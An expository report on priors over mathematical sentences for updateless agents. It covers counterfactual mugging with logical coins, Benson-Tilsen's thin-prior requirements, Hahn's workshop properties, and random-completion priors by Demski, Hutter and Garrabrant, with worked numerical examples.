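# Probability distributions over mathematical sentences as priors for updateless agents

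## Why an updateless agent needs a prior over mathematics

In decision theory, an updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility under a fixed probability distribution, called its commitment prior, and then follows that policy whatever it later learns. A policy specifies in advance what the agent does for each thing it might observe or compute, so the agent can still act differently on different evidence. The more familiar kind of agent instead revises its probabilities as evidence comes in and uses the revised probabilities to choose each act.

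For physical facts, such as how a coin landed, the commitment prior can be an ordinary probability distribution over ways the world might be. Such a distribution works less well for mathematical facts, because the usual rules of probability give every mathematical truth probability 1, while an agent with limited time does not know most of them. The agent learns mathematical facts by computing, much as it learns physical facts by observing. To treat its own calculations updatelessly too, it needs a commitment prior over mathematical sentences that assigns probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 to some sentences the agent will later prove or refute.

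### Counterfactual mugging

The case for updateless agents begins with a thought experiment from *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Vladimir Nesov's post on the web forum LessWrong. Omega is a predictor that is always honest and can work out what a person would do even in a situation that never arises. It tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the person for $100. On heads, it pays $10,000, but only if the person would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has come up tails, and Omega has explained all this, said that it will never repeat the offer, and asked for the money.

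An agent that updates on the toss refuses to pay because it would lose $100 and gain nothing. Before the toss, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950, and the expected value of refusing is zero. If the agent had known about the offer then, it would have signed a contract to pay. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* points out that causal and evidential decision theory, the two most common accounts of rational choice, both lead to this reversal. The reversal gives an agent an incentive to replace its way of making decisions. An agent with no such incentive is called reflectively stable.

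*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a card game that has the same structure but doesn't require anything as exotic as Omega. Alice draws a card, High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. If the card is low, Alice does best in that moment by showing it, because Bob then says 0 and she loses nothing. But Bob reasons well about Alice, so if she shows her low cards, he will know that a hidden card is high. She then loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, which averages 50 cents a game. If she never shows a card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. To keep her secret when the card is high, she has to accept a 25-cent loss when it is low.

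Wei Dai turned the idea into a general procedure in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), the first statement of what people now call updateless decision theory. Dai's agent has a list of programs that might describe its world, with a weight for each. When an input arrives, the agent keeps every program at its original weight, even those that don't fit the input, and looks for the output that would lead to the best results across the whole list. Finding that output is a mathematical problem, because the agent has to predict what large programs will do for each output it could give. Dai called handling uncertainty about such predictions an open problem and used a placeholder, a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that supplies the probabilities by some unspecified method.

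### Uncertainty about what follows from the axioms

Dai uses a placeholder where a theory of logical uncertainty is needed. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty, caused by limited computation, about what follows from things one already accepts. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, illustrates it with the 10^100th decimal digit of pi. The definition of pi determines this digit, but nobody has the computing power to calculate it, so most people would give each of the ten possible values a probability of about one tenth.

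To state the difficulty exactly, take the sentences of a formal language and give each sentence A a probability P(A). The usual language is that of Peano arithmetic, or PA, the standard first-order axioms for the natural numbers. PA settles the result of every computation that halts. Finding a given binary digit of pi is such a computation, so PA proves either the sentence that the digit is 0 or the sentence that it is 1. An assignment of probabilities is coherent if it gives theorems 1 and contradictions 0, and satisfies

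P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B)

for all sentences A and B. If A is a theorem, the equation reduces to P(B) + P(not B) = 1, which is what anyone would want. The trouble lies in the clause about theorems. Suppose the digit is in fact 0. Then "the digit is 0" is a theorem of PA, and a distribution that is coherent with respect to PA gives it probability 1 before anyone has computed anything. Yuan concludes that coherence is too strong a demand to capture uncertainty about the digits of pi.

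The statistician Leonard Savage, a founder of the theory of personal probability, used the digits of pi to illustrate a difficulty for that theory. Someone who has to bet money on a remote digit can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. In a 1967 reply, Ian Hacking called the problem "entirely general". Savage objected to the wasted effort, but in the bet with Omega, an agent can lose by knowing the digit even when computing it is free.

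### The bet on a digit of pi

Six months after his first post, Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaced the coin toss with the question of whether the 10,000th decimal digit of pi is even (it is 8). A mathematical fact used this way is called a logical coin. It can stand in for a coin toss because nobody involved has computed it yet. From here on, this report uses the version of the bet in Demski's *Naturalistic Logical Updates* (2016). Omega commits to the following rule before computing the millionth binary digit of pi. If the digit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit is 1, Omega pays the agent $10,000, provided the agent would have paid the $100 had the digit been 0. Omega then computes the digit, reports that it is 0, and asks for the money.

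Let p be the prior probability that the digit is 1. A policy of paying is worth

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100

dollars, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. At even odds paying comes to $4,950, as with the coin. The break-even point is p = 100/10,100 = 1/101, a little under one per cent. So the prior can be badly wrong about the odds and still recommend paying, as long as it leaves the digit 1 more than one chance in 101. What it cannot do is know the answer. With p = 0 the same policy is worth −$100.

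The calculation depends on Omega committing to the game in advance. A predictor that looked up the digit first and made the offer only when the answer was 0 could take money from such an agent every time. Several readers of Nesov's and Slepnev's posts raised this worry, and Nesov answered that Omega's decision to run the game does not depend on the outcome.

It is less obvious what Omega is predicting when the digit is really 1. Omega has to establish what the agent would do if the digit were 0, a result the agent can never reach by calculating correctly. In Nesov's proposal, Omega finds the place where the agent's program computes the digit, substitutes the other value, and runs the rest. For example, a program that calculates the digit and pays only if it gets 1 appears willing to pay in the world where the digit is 1. But after Omega's substitution the calculation returns 0, the program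 refuses to pay, and Omega keeps the $10,000.

One commenter asked how the surgery would work if the question were whether 0 is odd, and argued that the result must depend on arbitrary details of how Omega works. Nesov agreed that a fact as pervasive as the parity of 1 would be much harder to remove from an agent's mind than one remote digit, but thought the difference was one of degree. The commenter also suggested a simpler interpretation, in which Omega runs the agent on the message "the digit is 0" and observes what it does, which has a definite result for any program. This interpretation also suggests a reason to pay, which Demski credits to Scott Garrabrant. An agent that has just proved the digit to be 0 might be inside Omega's simulation, with its reasoning tampered with, so it does best to follow a policy it would have endorsed beforehand.

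### The ignorant agent and its informed successor

In March 2012 Wei Dai posted a puzzle called *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. A paperclip maximizer learns that the millionth digit of pi is odd, and that Omega has therefore put it in charge of a universe that can yield either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have put a staple maximizer in charge of a universe that could yield either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. The staple maximizer now asks for control, arguing that before either of them knew the digit, both would have agreed to swap. Dai did not say whether the paperclip maximizer should hand over control.

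A week later, Vladimir Slepnev's *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) reduced the puzzle to counterfactual mugging with a logical coin and argued for paying. It treats precommitment as writing a successor. Suppose an AI has to write a program P that will meet Omega, and the AI will receive whatever P wins or loses. The AI doesn't have time to compute the digit, but P will have all the computing power it needs. The only design choice that matters is whether P pays when Omega asks. In the running example, a P that pays earns the AI $10,000 if the digit is 1 and costs it $100 if the digit is 0. The choice is therefore a bet on the digit, and an AI that gives the digit even odds will accept it. When P later meets Omega, it pays even though it has proved that the digit is 0.

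The ignorant AI would not build a successor that judged the offer by its own, better knowledge, because that successor would refuse. The same holds if the successor is the AI itself an hour later, with more theorems proved. In Demski's terms, "dumb" agents do not want to become "smart" ones, and an agent whose beliefs improve as it proves theorems will be inconsistent over time. This counts against relying on any scheme whose main virtue is that its probabilities improve with more computation. Slepnev concluded that the agent seems to need an unchanging "logical prior" over mathematical statements, written in at the start.

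P will know the digit, but letting P act on it gives P nothing further to condition on. Omega asks for money only when the digit is 0, so an instruction for what to do when asked is already an instruction for what to do when the digit is 0. The objection that P should be free to act on the digit was raised against a draft of the argument in the discussion under Dai's post, and Slepnev briefly thought it fatal.

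An objection from one commenter, about what P learns, is harder to answer. When a physical coin lands tails, the agent learns which of two possible situations it is in, and the other keeps its weight in the prior. When P computes the digit, it learns that the situation in which Omega pays was never one of the possibilities. This is a real difference between the two kinds of coin, but it does not refute the argument about the successor, because the AI that writes P has not learned the digit and must still choose P's policy. To reject that argument, one would have to deny that an agent should bet on digits by probabilities at all. Slepnev allowed for this in the draft, remarking that perhaps the argument only shows how odd it is to represent logical uncertainty by probabilities.

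### Worlds where 2 + 2 = 5

Slepnev was uncomfortable with the conclusion. From P's point of view, being asked to pay because the digit is 0 looks much like being asked to pay because 2 + 2 = 4. An agent with a fixed logical prior would go on giving weight to impossible worlds, meaning worlds that contradict a mathematical truth. Slepnev asked whether the agent should keep caring about worlds where 2 + 2 = 5, and accept bargains that help its copies there, after it has worked out that 2 + 2 = 4. Dai had asked how far an agent should pretend to be ignorant, and whether this should extend to deals it would have made before knowing that 1 + 1 = 2.

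Part of the worry goes away if the prior reflects what the agent's makers did not know when they built it. They knew that 2 + 2 = 4, so they had no reason to hedge against its being false. But a sufficiently capable successor may find the millionth digit of pi just as obvious, and the argument implies that it should pay anyway. Another commenter thought the whole notion involved a type error, because sentences are part of how an agent describes things, and an agent can care about the things but hardly about the sentences. The discussion under Slepnev's post also separated the question of what kind of AI to write from the question of what someone who already knows the digit has reason to do, which the successor argument tends to run together. A logical prior is very likely the right answer to the first question, but the second is much harder to answer.

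### A plain bet on the same digit

An updateless agent should still compute digits of pi in some problems. In *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), Slepnev contrasts Omega's offer with an ordinary bet. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent $10,000 if the digit is 1 against a loss of $100 if it is 0, and gives it time to calculate before answering. At even odds, accepting without calculating is worth $4,950. Calculating first, and accepting only if the digit is 1, is worth 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $5,000 if the calculation costs nothing, so the agent should calculate.

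| Policy | Plain bet | Omega's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the digit | $0 | $0 |
| Accept, or pay, whatever the digit | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| Calculate, then accept or pay only if the digit is 1 | $5,000 | $0 |

The same prior, with even odds on the digit, produces both columns. In the plain bet, what the agent gets when the digit is 1 depends only on what it does when the digit is 1, so it can safely decline the bet when the digit is 0. In Omega's offer, the payment when the digit is 1 depends on what the agent would do if the digit were 0. The agent therefore uses its calculation in the plain bet and disregards it in Omega's offer, without revising the prior.

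This requires more of the prior than ignorance. To rank the third policy correctly in the plain bet, the prior must assign a high probability that the agent's calculation gives the true digit, without favoring any particular digit. To rank the second policy correctly in Omega's offer, it must connect the agent's policy with Omega's prediction. *Two Types of Updatelessness* similarly says that the agent should be updateless enough about logic to give Omega the money, but not so ignorant that it misses the structure of the problem and does "some random thing".

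## What the prior must do

Benson-Tilsen's *Open problem* states four requirements for a commitment prior over mathematics, which it calls a thin logical prior. Benson-Tilsen's *Index of some decision theory posts* condenses them into the question of whether there is a very easily computable prior over logical facts that performs well, in some sense, once the agent updates it on the results of computations. A 2013 workshop produced an older list of four properties, and the two lists are hard to satisfy together.

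### The thin-prior problem

Benson-Tilsen treats a prior as a measure of how much an agent cares about each possible world. When an agent trades $100 in one world against $10,000 in another, its choice depends on the utilities multiplied by the probabilities, so giving a world less probability has the same effect as caring less about what happens there. An agent that updates on a computed digit therefore changes its goals, which is why the ignorant AI in Slepnev's argument does not want a successor that updates.

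With a physical coin, the remedy is to leave the original weights alone, but this is harder with a digit of pi. Thinking cannot reveal how a coin landed, whereas a prior over mathematical sentences is itself calculated, and a longer calculation may take in the digit. Benson-Tilsen's first requirement is that the prior should absorb no new mathematical facts as the agent computes it more precisely. A prior fails this requirement if refining it lowers the probability of worlds because they violate some mathematical fact. Suppose an hour of computing yields a probability of 1/2 that the digit is 1, and a day of computing yields 1/1000. The agent has not conditioned on anything, yet the value of paying Omega has fallen from $4,950 to −$89.90, so the agent would pay after an hour of computing but refuse after a day.

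Facts that are in the prior from the start do no such harm. The agent will not pay Omega in bets on those facts, but no earlier version of it wanted to. Benson-Tilsen would also accept a prior that is "updateless enough", perhaps judged by whether the resulting agent is reflectively stable. In Omega's bet, a drift in probability from 1/2 to 1/50 would be tolerable, because paying would still be worth $102 in expectation.

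The prior must be uncertain about the results of computations, not just about the axioms. An agent might be unsure whether the axioms of PA hold and still be sure what they imply about the digit. *A failed attempt at Updatelessness using Universal Inductors* attributes its failure to confusing these two kinds of uncertainty. Its agent was updateless about which theory it was in, but not about computations.

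The prior must also contain the consequences of policies, including policies the agent will never follow and cases that are mathematically impossible. Classical logic can't determine these consequences, since anything follows from a contradiction. *Logical Uncertainty*, on the Alignment Forum, gives the example of a bet on whether the googolth digit of pi is odd or even. The parity that the digit does not have is a false assumption, so it implies that the bettor will win $1 billion. If the bettor assigns each parity a probability of 1/2, the bet then seems worth at least half a billion dollars, whatever the actual stakes.

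*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) lists sensible answers to such "counterpossible" questions among seventeen desiderata for reasoning about mathematics, collected from the literature. The paper notes that mathematicians answer these questions well enough. Asked what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, a mathematician says that there would be non-modular elliptic curves, not that everything would follow. For Omega's bet, the prior likewise has to support the answer that if the digit were 1, Omega would pay an agent whose policy is to pay.

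Finally, the prior must let the agent learn from computations. In the plain bet with the bookmaker, this adds only $50 to the expected value, but in problems where nearly every policy is bad without some calculation, it could account for almost all of the expected value.

### Thin priors and small priors

Benson-Tilsen's fourth requirement is that the prior be thin rather than small. A small prior, an idea the post credits to Paul Christiano, is a finite belief state that the agent computes once. The agent uses it to decide which computations to run next, the results determine what it does after that, and so on. The AI in Slepnev's argument can work this way because it uses its beliefs only once, to choose the program P.

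A small prior incorporates no new facts because nobody refines it. Benson-Tilsen calls the resulting stability "somewhat trivial". Someone predicting the agent's behavior in a new situation can say only that it will do whatever looked best when it fixed its beliefs. To find out what that was, they may have to study a successor program they understand much less well than the original agent.

A thin prior is one the agent can keep consulting. The agent can ask about new sentences, ask for more precise answers and condition on the results of long computations, and all the answers come from the same fixed weights. A thin prior is desirable because anyone analyzing the agent could then treat those weights as its beliefs throughout its life. The distinction between small and thin priors is not absolute. Benson-Tilsen would accept a small prior if it contained enough for the agent to learn from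 future computations and people understood it well enough to rely on it for AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what their makers intend.

### Two mathematical forms

The simplest form for a thin prior is a probability distribution over truth assignments. If all the sentences of the language are listed in some order, an infinite string of 0s and 1s marks each one as false or true. The prior is a distribution over such strings, an element of Δ(2^ω). Benson-Tilsen suggests two restrictions. One is that the distribution should give probability 1 to propositionally consistent strings, meaning those that respect "and", "or" and "not". For example, a string that marks A and B as true must also mark "A and B" as true.

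Propositional consistency is much weaker than consistency with PA. Propositional logic treats a sentence such as "there is a number x such that ..." as a single unit. A string can therefore mark the sentence "the millionth binary digit of pi is 1" as true even if PA refutes it, so the prior still includes impossible worlds of the sort that Omega's bet requires.

The other restriction is on computing time. Let o be a finite record of the results of computations, for instance that a certain program returned 1. The agent should be able to calculate the probability P(o) in a time reasonable for the length of o. This limit also helps keep the digit out of the prior. The number 1,000,000 takes seven characters to write, while the known methods for finding the millionth binary digit of pi take more than a million steps. If the time allowed grows slowly enough with the length of the record, the agent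 cannot compute the digit as part of calculating P(o).

The alternative form is a function that takes the record o and returns a distribution. Here P[o](A) is the agent's best guess at whether A would be true if computations behaved as o specifies. Write o + B for the record o with the further result B added. If the function always satisfies

P[o + B](A) = P[o](A and B) / P[o](B),

then it contains nothing that a single distribution lacks. One can start from the distribution for the empty record and obtain all the others by ordinary conditioning.

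The function is more general because it need not satisfy the ratio condition. Suppose an agent will calculate the digit and pay only if it gets 1, and the prior gives the digit even odds. Since the agent is a program, "the agent pays" is a possible result of a computation. The probability that the agent pays and the probability that it pays and the digit is 1 are both 1/2, so conditioning on payment makes the digit certain to be 1. A causal counterfactual instead considers an intervention that makes the agent pay, and the digit keeps its even odds because the payment has no influence on pi. A function that returns 1/2 here violates the ratio condition, and no single distribution can reproduce it by conditioning.

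Benson-Tilsen mentions another variant that outputs a separate distribution for each action the agent might take. The prior would then directly include the consequences of actions, which the agent must derive in the simpler forms.

### Hahn's four properties

The older list comes from a workshop held in December 2013 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI agents. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* records work done there by Christiano, Hahn and others. They start with a mathematician who has finite memory and keeps only a stock S of sentences in mind. The mathematician's probabilities need to be coherent only on S. Two equivalent sentences must get the same probability if their equivalence can be proved using only sentences in S. If the proof needs sentences outside S, the mathematician may remain unsure that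 they are equivalent. So someone who is certain of the axioms of PA can still give even odds to a claim about a digit of pi if the steps of the calculation lie outside S.

Hahn's note lists four properties that the prior should have beyond coherence. One is that the prior should be a computable function of S, with a quick way to approximate the result of conditioning on any new axiom. Another is that, as S grows toward the whole language, the probabilities should approach a coherent limit that does not depend on the order in which sentences are added.

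A simple example shows why stability matters. Suppose the prior gives equal probability to every consistent way of marking the sentences in S true or false. Let A be the sentence that the digit is 1. If S contains only A and its negation, A gets probability 1/2. Now suppose we add seven sentences of the form "not A and D", each with a different, unrelated D that is not in S. If A is true, all seven must be false, so there is one possible assignment. If A is false, each can be true or false, so there are 128. The probability of A falls to 1/129, below the break-even point of 1/101, and the agent refuses Omega's offer, even though the added sentences have no bearing on pi. Adding seven sentences of the form "A and D" as well would bring the probability back to 1/2. In the discussion under *Results from MIRI's December Workshop*, a participant rejected a proposal to pick truth assignments at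 random partly because of this "nasty dependence on S".

Coherence in the limit is a weak guarantee on its own, though. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) objects that it places no constraint on any particular finite approximation. In the paper's example, a reasoner could be certain both that a program outputs 0 and that it outputs 1 until it runs the program, and still be coherent in the limit. An agent that settles on its policy at a finite stage must rely on the approximation.

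Hahn's third property is that a sentence of length n should get a probability of at least 2^−n unless coherence forces its probability to 0. This is meant to avoid giving a negligible probability to anything that might turn out to be true. Garrabrant and colleagues trace the general principle to the philosopher Rudolf Carnap, and note that Bayes' theorem can never move a probability away from 0. The lower bound also keeps the ratio condition usable, because one cannot divide by P[o](B) if it is 0.

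However, the floor is not enough to make the agent pay Omega. Since 2^−6 is 1/64 and 2^−7 is 1/128, the floor is above the break-even point of 1/101 only for sentences of at most six symbols, and a sentence about the millionth digit of pi is longer than that in any ordinary language. The floor also no longer applies to a sentence once S contains a refutation of it.

Last, the prior should take account of statistics. If the agent conditions on the statement that 90 per cent of a long series of sentences are true, it should give each sentence in the series a probability of about 0.9, unless coherence requires otherwise. Hahn calls this property subtle and difficult to formalize, and it took up most of the discussion at the workshop. Garrabrant and colleagues find an older version of the idea in Savage's 1967 paper, where a reasoner with nothing better to go on should set a claim's probability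 to the rate at which similar claims are true.

One participant in the later discussion called this problem "specialization", to distinguish it from generalization, which earlier proposals could already handle. If a prior learns from examples that a statement holds for all odd numbers, it should clearly predict that the statement holds for 994,543. It is less clear what probability it should assign if it has learned only that the statement holds for 90 per cent of numbers up to ten million, especially when 994,543 also belongs to another series with a different frequency. Abram Demski's prior, which completes a theory at random, fails on such cases and gives some sentences in the 90 per cent series a probability near 1/2.

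A prior that falls back on 1/2 happens to match the frequency of a binary digit of pi, so the failure would not show in that case. Suppose instead that Omega pays $10,000 if the three decimal digits of pi starting at the millionth place are 777, and asks for $100 if they are not. About one three-digit block in a thousand is 777, so a policy of paying is worth −$89.90 and the agent should refuse. A prior that fell back on 1/2 would value the same policy at $4,950.

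### Where the requirements conflict

A prior that absorbs no mathematical facts is easy to write down. We can toss a separate fair coin for every sentence that propositional logic treats as a unit, and let the results determine the rest. This prior is computable and propositionally consistent, and it gives the digit even odds however long anyone works on it. But it also uses separate coins for the digit, the output of the agent's own calculation, and Omega's prediction of what the agent would do. Even if the agent knows the rules of both bets, it gets the following values.

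| Policy | Plain bet | Omega's offer |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse whatever the digit | $0 | $2,500 |
| Accept, or pay, whatever the digit | $4,950 | $2,450 |
| Calculate, then accept or pay only if the result is 1 | $2,475 | $2,475 |

The agent makes the wrong choice both times. It accepts the plain bet without calculating because it expects its calculation to be no better than a guess. It refuses to pay Omega because it expects Omega to predict "would pay" half the time whatever its policy is, so paying the $100 appears to gain it nothing. Conditioning on computed results won't help either, because the result of one toss carries no information about any other.

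To repair this prior, we have to add the facts that a certain program outputs the digit and that Omega's prediction matches the agent's policy. These are facts about how programs behave, and Benson-Tilsen's requirements allow the prior to contain them from the start. But it is hard to decide which other facts to include, because each of the many steps in calculating the digit is at least as obvious as the claim that the program is correct. If a coherent prior assigns probability 1 to the starting point and to every step, it also assigns probability 1 to the result. The prior therefore has to contain enough facts about programs to predict their behavior in general, but not enough to determine this program's output.

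Hahn's finite stock of sentences partly solves this problem. Let S contain the sentences "the program returns 1" and "the digit is 1", along with a proof that they are equivalent, but none of the intermediate steps of the computation. Both sentences can then have probability 1/2, and an agent that later runs the program can condition on its output. This works only while S stays fixed. As S grows toward the whole language, it eventually includes the intermediate steps, and coherence then forces the probability that the digit is 1, conditional on the axioms of PA, to 0 or 1. Enlarging S is one way of thinking for longer, so the limit that Hahn asks for includes the kind of fact that Benson-Tilsen wants to keep out. The agent could avoid this by freezing S, but its prior would then cover only the finitely many sentences in S.

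A prior that is good at prediction causes similar trouble. Suppose a certain fast program has given the right answer for every digit checked so far, and the prior reflects this pattern. Its best prediction for the next digit is whatever the program outputs, and if computing the prior more precisely involves running the program, the prior comes to reflect the outcome of the logical coin. Benson-Tilsen's example is the logical inductor, whose prices come to reflect long computations that nobody has explicitly given it. Garrabrant and colleagues want their reasoner to assign good probabilities faster than deduction can prove the theorems. In a commitment prior, the same ability is a defect whenever the sentence is one that Omega might bet on.

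### Maximum entropy and human judgment

Benson-Tilsen compares the search for a thin prior to a solved problem in classical probability, which is to find a distribution that reflects given information about which of several possibilities is actual and adds nothing to it. The standard answer is the maximum-entropy distribution, which is as spread out as the information allows. A thin prior should likewise reflect a given set of computed results and add no further "logical information".

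Christiano had proposed something along these lines at the 2013 workshop. Hahn's note describes a first version, in which the prior is the coherent P that maximizes an entropy-like sum over the sentences in S. With the minus sign that entropy normally carries, the sum is

−Σ μ(A) P(A) log P(A),

where μ(A) is 2 to the minus length of A. If S contains only the sentence about the digit and its negation, and both have the same μ, the maximum is at 1/2. In a larger stock, P still has to be coherent, so the digit loses its even odds as soon as S contains the calculation. Classical maximum entropy has the same feature, but there it is harmless. The distribution has to respect everything that follows from the given information, and nobody minds if working this out takes a lot of mathematics. A thin prior has to leave most of that work undone. Benson-Tilsen asks, "how can you meta-think without doing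 any actual thinking?"

There may not be a single right answer. Benson-Tilsen suggests that counterfactuals could be partly subjective, as probabilities and utilities are. A good thin prior would then depend on human judgment as well as mathematics. A commenter agreed, but thought a solution should exist if the bar were lowered from "correct" to "not actively bad".

Omega's bet gives this reply some support, since every prior that gives the digit 1 a probability above 1/101 leads to the same policy. But this agreement depends on the stakes. If Omega offered $110 instead of $10,000, the break-even probability would be 100/210, or about 0.48, and two reasonable people who put the probability at 0.45 and 0.5 would want different policies.

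The commenter also didn't say what would count as actively bad. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)*, a later criticism of updateless decision theory, describes one plausible case, in which an agent follows a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about mathematics. It raises the possibility that a carefully constructed prior could make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is smart. Such a prior would protect the agent from its early mistakes, but the agent might then turn down Omega's offer, because by the time it is smart enough to trust its commitments, it may already have computed the millionth digit of pi.

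## Completing a theory at random

Suppose a random process accepts mathematical sentences one at a time, never contradicting itself, until it has accepted or ruled out every sentence of the language. The probability of a sentence can then be defined as the chance that the process accepts it. This gives a random-extension prior, which is coherent by construction. Conversely, every coherent distribution amounts to a weighting of complete, consistent theories, a 1964 result by the logician Haim Gaifman that *Inductive Coherence* cites. All the proposals below therefore amount to choosing a complete theory at random, and they differ in how much weight each theory gets.

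### Demski's construction

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) aims to extend algorithmic probability from sequences of bits to logical theories. Algorithmic probability assigns each sequence the probability that a universal computer prints it when fed random bits, which favors sequences with short programs. If the nth bit simply marked the nth sentence of a language as true or false, the bits could contradict each other logically, and "not A" would keep some probability even after conditioning on A.

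Demski instead enforces consistency during sampling. The process draws sentences at random forever, keeping each one unless it contradicts the sentences already kept. P(A) is the probability that A is eventually kept. Demski draws sentences from a random grammar that favors short ones. Hahn's restatement simplifies this by giving a sentence of length n weight 2^−n.

Suppose A and B are unrelated sentences, and the process chooses from six sentences: A, B, "A and B", and the negation of each. A and B count as one symbol each, and "A and B" counts as three. "Not" is ignored, so a sentence and its negation have the same weight. A, B and their negations then have weight 1/2 each, and the other two sentences have weight 1/8 each. The first sentence chosen is A with probability 4/18 and "A and B" with probability 1/18.

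If the process starts with A, then "A and B" is equivalent to B, and "not (A and B)" is equivalent to "not B", so B is true half the time. If it starts with "not (A and B)", the next useful draw is equally likely to be A, B or either of their negations. Drawing A or B makes the other false, while drawing either negation leaves the other sentence equally likely to be true or false.

| First sentence kept | Chance | Both true | Only A | Only B | Neither |
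|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4/18 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| not A | 4/18 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B | 4/18 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| not B | 4/18 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| A and B | 1/18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not (A and B) | 1/18 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 |
| Overall | 1 | 40/144 | 35/144 | 35/144 | 34/144 |

So P(A) is 75/144, or about 0.52, and P(A and B) is 40/144, or about 0.28. If A and B were independent fair coin flips, these would be 0.5 and 0.25. The difference comes from the runs that start with "A and B" or its negation. In general, the probability of a consistent sentence is at least the probability that the process draws it first, which is how Demski's prior meets the lower bound that Hahn asks for.

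Coherence is easy to see in the table. Every run ends in exactly one of the four complete theories, and A holds in two of them, one with B and one without. The equation P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) therefore adds up two columns. Demski's argument for an infinite language also relies on each sentence having some chance of being drawn every time, so that it comes up again and again. The process keeps every theorem, because a theorem never contradicts a consistent set, and it never keeps a contradiction. A consistent set is always consistent with at least one of a sentence and its negation, so the finished theory contains exactly one of the two, and the probabilities add up as they do in the table.

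No program can run this process exactly, because no program can decide in general whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski approximates it by repeated sampling. To estimate P(A), a program draws sentences one at a time, searches for a contradiction for t steps after each draw, and drops the latest sentence if it finds one. When A or "not A" turns up, the program adds one to a count y (for A) or n (for "not A"), increases t by one, and begins a new sample. Both counts start at 1, and the estimate is y/(y + n). As t grows, inconsistent samples become rarer, and the estimate converges to P(A). The prior is therefore limit-computable, but the program cannot determine how far off its current estimate is.

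### Coins, interpretations and worst cases

Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at MIRI, and Paul Christiano considered a simpler version. It goes through a list of candidate axioms in a fixed order. It accepts a candidate if the axioms accepted so far prove it and rejects it if they refute it. If they do neither, it tosses a fair coin to decide.

This is coherent for the same reason as Demski's prior, but the probabilities depend heavily on the order of the list. If A and B come before "A and B", they each get probability 1/2 and "A and B" gets 1/4. If "A and B" comes first, followed by A and then B, then "A and B" gets 1/2, A gets 3/4 and B gets 5/8. General laws can also get very low probabilities. If "φ(x) holds for every x" comes after a hundred of its undecided instances, all hundred coins have to land the right way before the process can accept the law, so its probability is at most 2^−100.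 Demski's process can draw the law before any of its instances.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic*, Hutter, Ng and colleagues (2012) ask what probability a sentence should have, given the probabilities of some others. They work in higher-order logic, which allows general statements about functions as well as objects. They want the probabilities to agree with what the reasoner already knows, allow a consistent method of inference, and reduce to ordinary deduction when they are all 0 or 1. The probabilities should also allow Bayesian induction, learning in the limit, and the confirmation of general laws.

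The Gaifman condition requires the probability that φ(x) holds for every x to equal the limit, as n grows, of the probability that φ holds for the first n things one can name. The Cournot condition, like Hahn's lower bound, requires a positive probability for any sentence that could be true. In its strongest form, which covers every consistent sentence, the Cournot condition conflicts with the Gaifman condition. For example, one can form a sentence by joining a few axioms of arithmetic to the claim that some number encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. This sentence is consistent if PA is, so the strong Cournot condition requires it to have a positive probability. But the axioms refute the claim for every number one can write down, so the Gaifman condition requires the sentence to have probability 0. Demski's prior gives every consistent sentence a positive probability, so it violates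 the Gaifman condition.

Hutter and colleagues settle for a weaker Cournot condition and prove that some distributions satisfy both. They put probabilities on interpretations, which fix what the language's symbols refer to and so make each sentence true or false. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the interpretations in which it is true. For example, one can list the sentences that hold in some interpretation of the permitted kind, choose for each sentence one such interpretation in which it holds, and give the chosen interpretations weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the reasoner starts with probabilities for only some sentences, Hutter and colleagues extend them to the rest by minimizing relative entropy, which adds as little information as possible.

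Scott Garrabrant's proposal treats the prior as a forecast. Let M be a model, an interpretation in which the axioms hold, and let μ(A) be a weight such as 2 to the minus length of A. The score of P in M is

Σ μ(A) log₂ P(A) + Σ μ(A) log₂ (1 − P(A)),

where the first sum runs over the sentences true in M and the second over those false in M. An adversary picks the model in which P scores worst, and the forecaster picks the P whose worst score is highest. Garrabrant proved that exactly one P does this and that it is coherent. If P(A) differed from P(A and B) + P(A and not B), one could adjust the three numbers so as to raise the score by the same amount in every model. This also gives a measure of how incoherent an assignment is, namely how much one could improve its score in all models at once.

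For the six sentences above, the best forecast gives each one probability 1/2. That is coherent only if A and B always have the same truth value, so learning A would make the forecaster certain of B, although nothing connects them. A richer language also contains the sentence "A and not B", and giving it probability 0 would risk an infinite loss, so learning A no longer makes the forecaster certain of B. But the probabilities still depend on which sentences the language contains and how long they are. On a finite set of sentences where each sentence and its negation have equal weight, Garrabrant's rule gives the same answer as Christiano's entropy formula. Garrabrant thought the prior was much worse than Demski's.

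### The 90 per cent example

The workshop participants considered Demski's prior more satisfactory than Hutter's until Christiano noticed a problem with how it handles statistics. Hahn's example uses a new symbol φ that the axioms don't constrain, so φ(1), φ(2), ... are logically independent. The process is as likely to draw φ(n) as its negation, so each φ(n) has probability 1/2. Hahn then conditions on the statement that exactly 90 per cent of φ(1), ..., φ(10^100) are true.

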